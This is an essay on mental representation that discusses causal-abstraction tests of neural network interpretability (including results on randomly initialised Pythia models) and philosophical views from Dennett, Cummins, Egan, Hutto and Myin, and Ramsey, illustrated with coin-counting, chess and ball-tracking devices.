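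The theorem's assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that, if we ignore rounding, different inputs almost surely produce different states in an untrained transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. They accept that some networks may be unable to produce every output. The theorem also covers only interventions that use values some input could produce. But researchers usually restrict themselves to such interventions, so this limit does little to make the result less worrying.

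### Tests on untrained networks

A recoding that exists in theory might be impossible to find, so Sutter and colleagues trained three kinds. The simplest left the units unchanged and searched for groups of them. Linear recodings could rotate or reflect the state space. Non-linear recodings used a second neural network that could bend the space in complicated but reversible ways. To score each recoding, they replaced inner values with values from other inputs and counted how often the network's output matched the algorithm's prediction.

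The first experiment used a small network trained on the task with two pairs of objects. With linear recodings, the scores for checking the pairs fell substantially in the third layer, which suggests that the separate checks are easier to find in the earlier layers. With non-linear recodings, the scores were almost perfect in every layer, so an experimenter who used only these would miss the evidence about where the checks take place. The most complex recodings also scored over 80 per cent on an untrained network with random connections.

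Sutter and colleagues ran their other experiments on Pythia, a family of language models. After a sentence about Juana and Kristi finding a mango, the model had to complete "Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records the order of the names. The two smallest models, with 31 and 70 million parameters, never learned the task. Yet at every size tested, up to 410 million parameters, the researchers could align the algorithm perfectly with a randomly initialised model.

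These results show that a high score is not enough to establish that a network uses an algorithm. A model with random connections can't complete the sentence correctly, so it can hardly be keeping track of the order of the names. The recoding must have supplied much of the structure.

Geiger and colleagues summarise these experiments more reassuringly, saying that Sutter and colleagues found it strikingly difficult to learn the required interventions. This is true of one algorithm for the task with two pairs. That algorithm copies the first object into an inner variable and then computes the answer in one step, and all three kinds of recoding scored about 50 per cent on it. But the non-linear recodings worked well for the other algorithms, so the difficulty of finding a recoding rules out some false claims, but not enough of them.

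### Restricting the mapping

A natural response is to allow only simple recodings. In the coin device, we can recover a by adding u and v, which a single later unit could do. But no weighted sum of u and v indicates whether the box has equal numbers of the two kinds of coin, for the same reason that brains may need cells with mixed selectivity. Allowing only linear recodings therefore keeps the description in terms of a and b and excludes the one in terms of a and s.

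The Pythia experiments give some support to this restriction. The 410-million-parameter model started to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. The most complex recodings scored almost perfectly from the start of training, whereas the scores of linear recodings rose roughly in step with the model's performance. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them to favour linear recodings, but that they can't justify the inclination formally. Linear recodings sometimes scored higher than the model itself did on the task, so even they may add something the model lacks.

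Considering only linear recodings can also miss vehicles that a network actually uses. In 2024, Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols. The networks stored each symbol as a direction and its position in the sequence as a size. Suppose the first symbol has size 1 and the second has size 0.1. If both are the same symbol, the network stores 1.1 in a single direction, and no other direction carries the second symbol alone. To recover the second symbol, a later process must first identify and subtract the larger component, which a linear recoding cannot do.

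According to Geiger and colleagues, researchers have not yet found an inner variable with a non-linear vehicle in a pretrained large language model. This may be partly because they mostly look for linear ones. Simplicity is a useful guide to where to look first, but we need another reason to think that the system uses what we have found.

### Testing the vehicle on new inputs

One such reason is that the same recoding works for inputs that the researchers didn't use to find it. When Sutter and colleagues trained a recoding on one set of names and tested it on a different set, its score was low, as a lookup table's would be. Their recodings had passed a weaker test, with new sentences that used familiar names, so the new inputs must differ enough from the training inputs to make memorisation useless.

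Geiger and colleagues think this is the main limit we should impose. They accept that a system implements an algorithm whenever any recoding connects the two, but they deny that every such implementation explains the system's behaviour. We usually want to know what a child or a network will do in new circumstances. If a child compares shapes and faces by checking each pair for sameness, we should expect the child to do equally well with arrows that point up or down. If the child fails, the inner state represented at most sameness within a narrower range of objects. They also cite 2025 work by Jing Huang and colleagues, who used linear recodings to find inner variables and could then predict how well language models would do on new versions of a task.

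This is a good test of a claim about a general content, and Shea similarly connects representation with a network's ability to generalise. But a failure is harder to interpret, because a network might use a separate vehicle for each familiar name, and then a recoding that works only for those names would be correct. We have to compare the recoding with the network's own behaviour. If the network handles new names and the recoding does not, the recoding has probably missed the vehicle. If both fail, the vehicle may have a narrow content.

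### Use by later processes

We can also require that a later process use the proposed vehicle. In the circuit with two inner units, the output reads only the unit that holds the final answer. So although a recoding makes separate checks of the pairs appear, we have a reason to deny that the circuit uses them unless we find such checks inside that unit.

In the coin device, moving the state along the a-direction changes the number of one-pound coins and therefore the output, but this doesn't show that the device uses a separately. The next stage computes only the total value, so replacing two one-pound coins with a single two-pound coin leaves the output unchanged. The device uses a only as a contribution to that total. If we added a second process that counted out one-pound coins as change, it would have to read the a-direction, and a would then have a separate use.

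Interventions can also produce states that never normally occur. If the box always contains exactly one coin, removing only *a* puts the device into a state that no real box would produce. We then learn what the later process would do with that state, which may differ from what it does in ordinary use. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by choosing replacement values that lead to states that do normally occur, but this leaves them fewer interventions to test.

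### A function that makes error possible

Suppose a network almost always judges correctly whether two objects are the same, but treats one mismatched pair as a match. We would like to say that it misrepresents this pair. But another model, whose inner variable means "the objects are the same, or they are this pair", fits the network perfectly, and under that model the network makes no mistake. The same problem arises for a brain region whose activity reliably indicates "face or socket".

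Causal abstraction alone can't settle the matter, because the model without errors is more accurate. Geiger and colleagues point out that we can speak of misrepresentation here only if we sometimes prefer a less accurate abstraction. They suggest we might prefer one that is simpler, or one towards which the larger system tends to correct itself.

Shea's account of function gives a further reason. If training strengthened the network's connections because they helped it to recognise sameness, then its function is to recognise sameness, and its response to the mismatched pair is an error. The same reasoning excludes the untrained networks, since no training, selection or design has given their inner states the function of keeping track of names. But function alone does not identify the vehicle. A trained network may have the function of completing sentences correctly, and we could still describe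 its inner states with a recoding that plays no part in how it completes them. Once we have used the function to establish what counts as an error, we still need evidence about later processes to identify the inner state responsible for it.

### Is the vehicle a privileged element?

A direction or region that passes these tests is a privileged element, even if it is not a separate part. If the coin device had a process that used *a* alone, we could single out the *a*-direction as the vehicle for the number of one-pound coins, even though both units would contribute to it and also help store the number of two-pound coins.

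The device could contain other vehicles besides the a-direction. Unit u is proportional to the total number of coins, and another process might use that number. The a-direction and unit u would then overlap, but each could have its own content and use. This is compatible with Williams and colleagues' view that different divisions of a network suit different purposes, as long as the evidence for each vehicle includes more than our interest in it. For example, if we remove the process that counts out one-pound coins, the device no longer uses a separately, even if we are still interested in a.

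A vehicle may also be hard to single out because it moves, as the cycles did when the rabbits learned new smells. But we could still identify it in each context if some process keeps reading it correctly, as with the pair of units whose trace could be in either their sum or their difference.

Anyone who says that a state of the whole system represents something, but that nothing in the system is privileged, faces a difficulty. If interventions, new inputs and later processes all favour one state or direction as the vehicle, it is privileged. If they don't favour any, a recoding that assigns the content to one state is no better supported than a recoding that assigns it to another. The system might still have the content in some other sense, but we would have no reason to say that any particular inner state carries it.

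## Content ascribed to an agent without inner vehicles

Even if no inner state stands out as the vehicle of a content, we may have good reasons to ascribe the content to the whole system. *Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) quotes a well-known example from Daniel Dennett about a chess program. The designer of a rival program complained to Dennett that it "thinks it should get its queen out early". This was useful to know, because an opponent could usually chase the queen around the board. The program used many explicit representations, but none of them meant anything like "I should get my queen out early".

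Cummins describes several ways this could happen. The program might consider its pieces in order from lowest value to highest and stop when it finds an acceptable move. If it prefers aggressive moves, which are rare in the opening, it will reach the queen too soon. Or the program might use poor tactics for controlling the centre, so that good opponents can create positions in which only the queen can protect its knights. Third, the program might contain an instruction to bring the queen out early and execute it.

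In the third case, Cummins denies that the program believes it should move its queen early, because executing a rule is different from representing it. A rubber band, for example, stretches when someone pulls it, but it doesn't represent a rule about stretching. For Cummins, a belief must be available as a premise in reasoning and open to evidence. The program represents the positions of the pieces in this way, but not the instruction to move the queen early. He concludes that the program contains information about the queen that helps explain its play but is neither represented nor believed.

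The designer's remark is also a prediction about games the program has not yet played. If the queen comes out only because good opponents force it out, it may stay on its starting square against a weak one.

### Interpretation and dispositions

Interpretationism is the view that a system believes or wants something if ascribing that belief or desire is part of the best way to make sense of its behaviour. To interpret a chess program, we assume that it is trying to win, knows where the pieces are, and will choose a move that serves its aims. Dennett calls this the intentional stance. We don't have to assume that the program plays perfectly. We can ascribe a belief about the queen, for example, to explain why a program that otherwise plays sensibly keeps making the same mistake.

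Dennett (1991) argues in *Real Patterns* that such an interpretation can describe something real. He counts a pattern as real if there is a description of the data that uses it and is shorter than a complete list. Imagine a picture with ten identical rows of 90 dots, in which ten black dots alternate with ten white ones. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits, but a short rule describes the whole picture. Now suppose nine dots have the wrong colour. Identifying each one takes 10 bits, so listing the exceptions adds 90 bits to the rule. This description is still much shorter than the full list, so the pattern is real, whether or not anyone has noticed it.

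Dennett applies this idea to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. If exactly three of a cell's eight neighbours are on, the cell is on at the next step. If exactly two are on, it stays as it is, and otherwise it is off. An arrangement of cells can work as a general-purpose computer, so it could play chess. To predict its next move from the rule for cells, we might have to follow trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. Someone who treats the arrangement as a chess player can often work out the likely move in their head, but may be wrong if the program plays badly.

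The philosopher Jerry Fodor thinks that beliefs are real only if we can find the order of behaviour in the brain as well, as sentences in a language of thought. Dennett replies that many small processes may together produce orderly behaviour even if none of them has that order itself. Evolution or learning can lead a system to follow a good rule without representing it, just as birds' wings conform to the principles of aerodynamics.

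His account allows more than one good interpretation. One observer may find a simple pattern with many exceptions, while another finds a complicated pattern with few. If both predict better than chance, there may be no further fact about which is right. Two observers could then ascribe somewhat different beliefs to the same animal, and neither would be mistaken.

Dispositional accounts of belief also require no inner vehicles, but for a different reason. On these accounts, to believe something is to be disposed to act, and perhaps to think and feel, in certain ways. An ascription is true because of what the agent would do, whether or not it belongs to the best interpretation. In 1949, Gilbert Ryle gave the example of someone who believes that the ice is dangerously thin. Such a person skates warily, warns other skaters and imagines possible disasters.

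The chess program has only a few of the relevant dispositions. It moves its queen early, but it doesn't recommend this to anyone or reconsider after losing the queen. A dispositional account can therefore say that the program only partly resembles a believer, while an interpretationist may accept the ascription because it works. Cummins's two requirements for belief fit a dispositional account quite well, since an agent can also be disposed to use something as a premise and to revise it in response to evidence.

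Dispositional accounts face a difficulty because the effects of a belief depend on the agent's desires. Someone who believes the ice is thin may still head straight for it if they want a cold bath. Defining either beliefs or desires by what people do therefore requires mentioning the other, which makes the definitions circular. Schlosser (2020), in *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable*, argues that behaviourists can avoid this circle as functionalists do, by defining all the states together by their places in one causal network, but only if they refer to the causal bases of dispositions, the underlying states that produce the behaviour. A dispositional account that does this accepts inner causes, although the causal bases of different beliefs might still overlap in the brain.

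### Does science need contents in the brain?

Some philosophers argue that intelligent behaviour itself shows that the brain contains structured representations. For example, anyone who can understand "The dog chased the cat" can also understand "The cat chased the dog". These philosophers explain this by supposing that the brain combines inner symbols, much as a computer program does.

The philosopher John Symons rejected this inference in 2001. He proposed that linguistic and other representational structures are complex targets for the development of individual brains. The grammar of English, for instance, describes what a child's brain must achieve as the child learns to speak. We need the grammar to explain what the child is learning, but that doesn't mean the brain contains a copy of it. Symons thinks psychology needs to talk about representations, but he doesn't locate them in the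 brain.

Symons is right that a description of what a brain achieves need not describe how it works, but we still need to explain how the brain achieves it. A child who understands a new sentence can't be remembering it, so something in the child's brain must combine what the child knows about the words. That process might involve structured representations after all.

Frances Egan locates computation in the brain but separates it from most of what we call content. In *How to Think about Mental Content*, she argues that a computational theory specifies a mathematical function that a mechanism computes. In one of her examples, a theory of reaching, the motor system subtracts the hand's position from the target's. If the target is at (30, 10) and the hand is at (12, 4), the result is (18, 6), the distance the hand has to move in each direction.

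According to Egan, the theory itself describes the mechanism only as subtracting vectors. We add that the vectors stand for the positions of a hand and a cup so that the theory connects with what we wanted to explain, which is how people reach for things. She calls this addition an intentional gloss. In a different environment, the same mechanism would still subtract vectors, but this might not help anyone reach for anything.

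Egan's account is compatible with a great deal of entanglement, because it doesn't require a separate vehicle for every intermediate step. To say that a mechanism subtracts, we need to match its physical inputs and outputs with vectors. But the account, like causal abstraction, needs limits on which matchings count. We could also object that the gloss does more than connect the theory with our interests. A person who subtracts vectors will reach the cup only if the vectors correspond to the positions of the hand and the cup. Egan can accept that this fact about the environment helps explain the person's success, but deny that it belongs to the computational theory.

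Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin go further and deny that basic cognition has any content. They distinguish being directed at something from representing it, whereas many philosophers assume the two are the same, as Schlicht and Starzak (2019) explain in *Prospects of enactivist approaches to intentionality and cognition*. On Hutto and Myin's view, an animal can be directed at an object without representing it as being any particular way, so nothing about the animal's attitude is true or false. Hutto describes intentionality as "an attitude of the whole organism expressed in their behavior". He and Myin hold that content arises only when humans master language and other shared practices.

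Hutto and Myin apply this view to basic remembering and imagining as well as perception. They would presumably say that a monkey waiting for a hidden ball is directed at the ball, but that neither the monkey nor its brain represents where the ball is. Dennett could agree about the brain and still say that the monkey believes the ball is near the top of the screen.

Schlicht and Starzak ask what the brain contributes to perception if it doesn't produce representations. Hutto and Myin can answer that the brain makes the animal sensitive to information and guides its actions. Errors are harder to explain. When a monkey puts the paddle too high, we can say that it failed to intercept the ball, but we may also want to say that the monkey took the ball to be higher than it was. That could explain both the position of the paddle and where the monkey looks next. Hutto and Myin can't say this about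 basic cognition, because taking the ball to be higher than it is means misrepresenting it.

### Ramsey's objection to tacit representation

William Ramsey, who with Stich and Garon argued that some networks leave no room for discrete beliefs, later criticized more broadly how cognitive scientists use the word "representation". His *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) sets what he calls the job description challenge. Anyone who claims that an inner state is a representation must explain how it functions as one, not just what it is about. *Metaphor and Truth* (Tonneau, 2011), a review of the book, repeats Ramsey's comparison with a pump. A scientist who calls a structure a pump but says only that it absorbs a chemical has described something more like a sponge.

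Ramsey thinks that tacit representation fails this challenge. *Tacit representation and its problems* describes it as knowledge or information that a system supposedly represents "inexplicitly" and that is closely linked to the system's dispositions. Researchers may say, for example, that a network's connections together represent a category because the network sorts members of the category correctly. Ramsey objects that this only redescribes what the network is disposed to do. By the same standard, as Tonneau reports, a copying machine knows how to collate papers, and a vase represents the fact that it will break if hit hard enough.

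A robot built by Christopher Longuet-Higgins shows what tacit representation lacks. *Representation in dynamical and embodied cognition* (Keijzer, 2002) quotes a description of it. The robot moves around on a table and rings a bell when it reaches the edge, although it has no sensor to detect the edge. As it moves, its main wheels turn two small wheels, which move a piece of sandpaper under the robot. The sandpaper has the same shape as the table and a ridge along its edge. When a small wheel hits the ridge, it closes a circuit and the bell rings. The position of the small wheels on the sandpaper stands in for the robot's position on the table, and we can see how the robot uses it.

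Ramsey accepts representations that are part of a model a system uses in place of the thing modelled. Keijzer also thinks cognitive science needs such models to justify saying that an agent has representations inside it. People use words and maps as representations, but we can't assume that what is true of a whole person is also true of the parts of their brain.

Tonneau doubts that even inner models meet Ramsey's standard. A drawing or a piece of driftwood becomes a map only when someone uses it as one, and there is no small person inside the brain to use an inner map. The sandpaper robot weakens this objection, because a simple circuit uses the position of the wheels without understanding anything. If we require a user that understands what the map stands for, we rule out inner representation by definition.

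Ramsey's objection is convincing against anyone who infers an inner representation from successful behaviour alone. It doesn't refute Dennett, who ascribes the belief about the queen to the program, not to a part of it. Cummins could accept most of the objection, since he says the program has the information without representing it. Ramsey also thinks that a successful theory without inner representations would imply that beliefs don't exist. This follows only if beliefs must be inner representations, which interpretationists and dispositional theorists deny.

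### Patterns and counterfactuals

We may still wonder what an ascription explains if it doesn't name a working part. Defenders reply that it identifies a pattern that would have continued if the details had been different. *Dennett y el realismo fisicista* discusses an objection from Robert Nozick about extraterrestrials who can calculate every physical cause and so don't need the intentional stance. Dennett answered with the example of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares. The extraterrestrials could predict every movement of the stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords, but they would miss a real pattern unless they also saw that many other movements would have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market.

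This reply helps with the vase. Saying that the vase represents its own fragility adds nothing to saying that it would break, whereas treating the chess program as a player lets us predict its moves in positions it has never encountered. Dennett therefore has a reason to ascribe beliefs to the program but not to the vase. However, the reply doesn't show that the program's dispositions are inner representations, so it doesn't answer Ramsey's main point.

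In *Le patternalisme de Dennett*, Engel (1995) objects that the notion of a pattern is too weak for Dennett's purposes, and that Dennett avoids explaining exactly how beliefs and desires relate to more physical levels. Millhouse (2021) proposes a stricter test based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system as having the pattern. If the system has the pattern to a high degree, a short program should be able to compute the interpretation. The test would presumably rule out the claim that a clock is playing chess, because the interpretation itself would have to contain all the moves.

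Even when a pattern passes this test, we may not know why it exists. The ascription explains the program's moves well enough for an opponent who wants to win, who may only need to know that the program brings its queen out early. It doesn't explain them well enough for a programmer who wants to fix the problem, who has to know whether the cause is an instruction, the order in which the program considers its pieces, or the tactics that let opponents force the queen out.

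### A lookup table and a compact network

Two systems can behave the same way but work very differently inside. In 1981, Ned Block imagined a machine that stored a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to a certain length, and argued that it would not be intelligent.

Suppose two devices play a simplified version of the monkeys' game. Each device receives the height of a ball at two successive moments, h₁ and h₂, as whole numbers from 0 to 99. The ball then moves out of sight at a constant speed for three more moments. Each device must put a paddle at the ball's final height,

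p = h₂ + 3(h₂ − h₁).

If the ball is at 40 and then at 44, the paddle should go to 56. We can let the paddle move beyond the visible range so that it can reach every answer.

The first device looks up the answer in a table with 10,000 entries, one for each pair of heights. The answers lie between −297 and 396, so each fits in 10 bits and the table takes 100,000 bits. The second device is a network with four connections. An inner unit computes the ball's speed, v = h₂ − h₁, and an output unit adds h₂ to three times v.

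Changing the devices shows how they differ. If we set v to −4 after the ball has risen from 40 to 44, the network puts the paddle at 32, as it would for a falling ball. If the ball stays hidden for four moments instead of three, we can correct all the network's answers by changing one connection from 3 to 4. In the table, we would have to rewrite 9,900 entries, all but the 100 for balls that stay at the same height. The table does have a stand-in for the past, because it must store the first height until the second arrives, but it doesn't compute the ball's speed as a separate step.

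An interpretationist who considers only behaviour must ascribe the same expectation to both devices, since the same formula describes all their answers. Someone who finds this implausible for the table may point out that such tables quickly become impossible to build. With ten heights instead of two, the table would need 10²⁰ entries. This explains why we are unlikely to meet a table that behaves like a person, but it doesn't settle what we should ascribe to one if we did. We could also object that the regularity in the table comes from whoever worked out its entries. An interpretationist who accepts this has to consider a system's history as well as its behaviour.

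Dispositional accounts give the same result if the only relevant disposition is to put the paddle in the right place. But they can also include dispositions to learn. If we gave each device a way to correct itself after a mistake, the network could adapt to a longer hidden stretch after very few trials, whereas a table that corrected one entry at a time would need thousands. A dispositional account could treat the devices differently because of this difference in behavior, without looking for an inner vehicle.

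Symons's proposal doesn't distinguish the two devices either, since the formula describes a target that both reach, and reaching it doesn't show that either contains the formula. Egan would say that both compute the same function from pairs of heights to paddle positions. A more detailed theory of the network would include the subtraction it performs first, but the claim that v stands for a ball's speed would still be a gloss, because the same network could use two prices to predict a third.

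Hutto and Myin would deny that either device has content. They would probably also deny that either is directed at the ball, since neither is an organism. If two animals had brains that worked like these devices, Hutto and Myin could say both were directed at the ball. They would have to describe the difference between the animals in terms of their mechanisms, without ascribing content to either.

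According to Ramsey, that both devices follow the formula is no reason to say that either represents it. The unit that computes v is a better candidate for a representation, because it has a separate role in the calculation. Tonneau reports that Ramsey accepts the inner inputs and outputs of subtasks as representations in classical computational theories, though he later doubts whether they play that role.

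A third device could meet Ramsey's challenge more clearly by keeping a running estimate of the ball's height while the ball is hidden. After seeing the ball at 40 and 44, it would update the estimate to 48, 52 and then 56, and move the paddle to 56. If we changed the estimate from 52 to 60, the paddle would go to 64. The estimate stands in for the hidden ball just as the small wheels stand in for the robot on the table. As with the networks in the Pong study, we could not tell from success at the game alone whether a device tracks the hidden ball.
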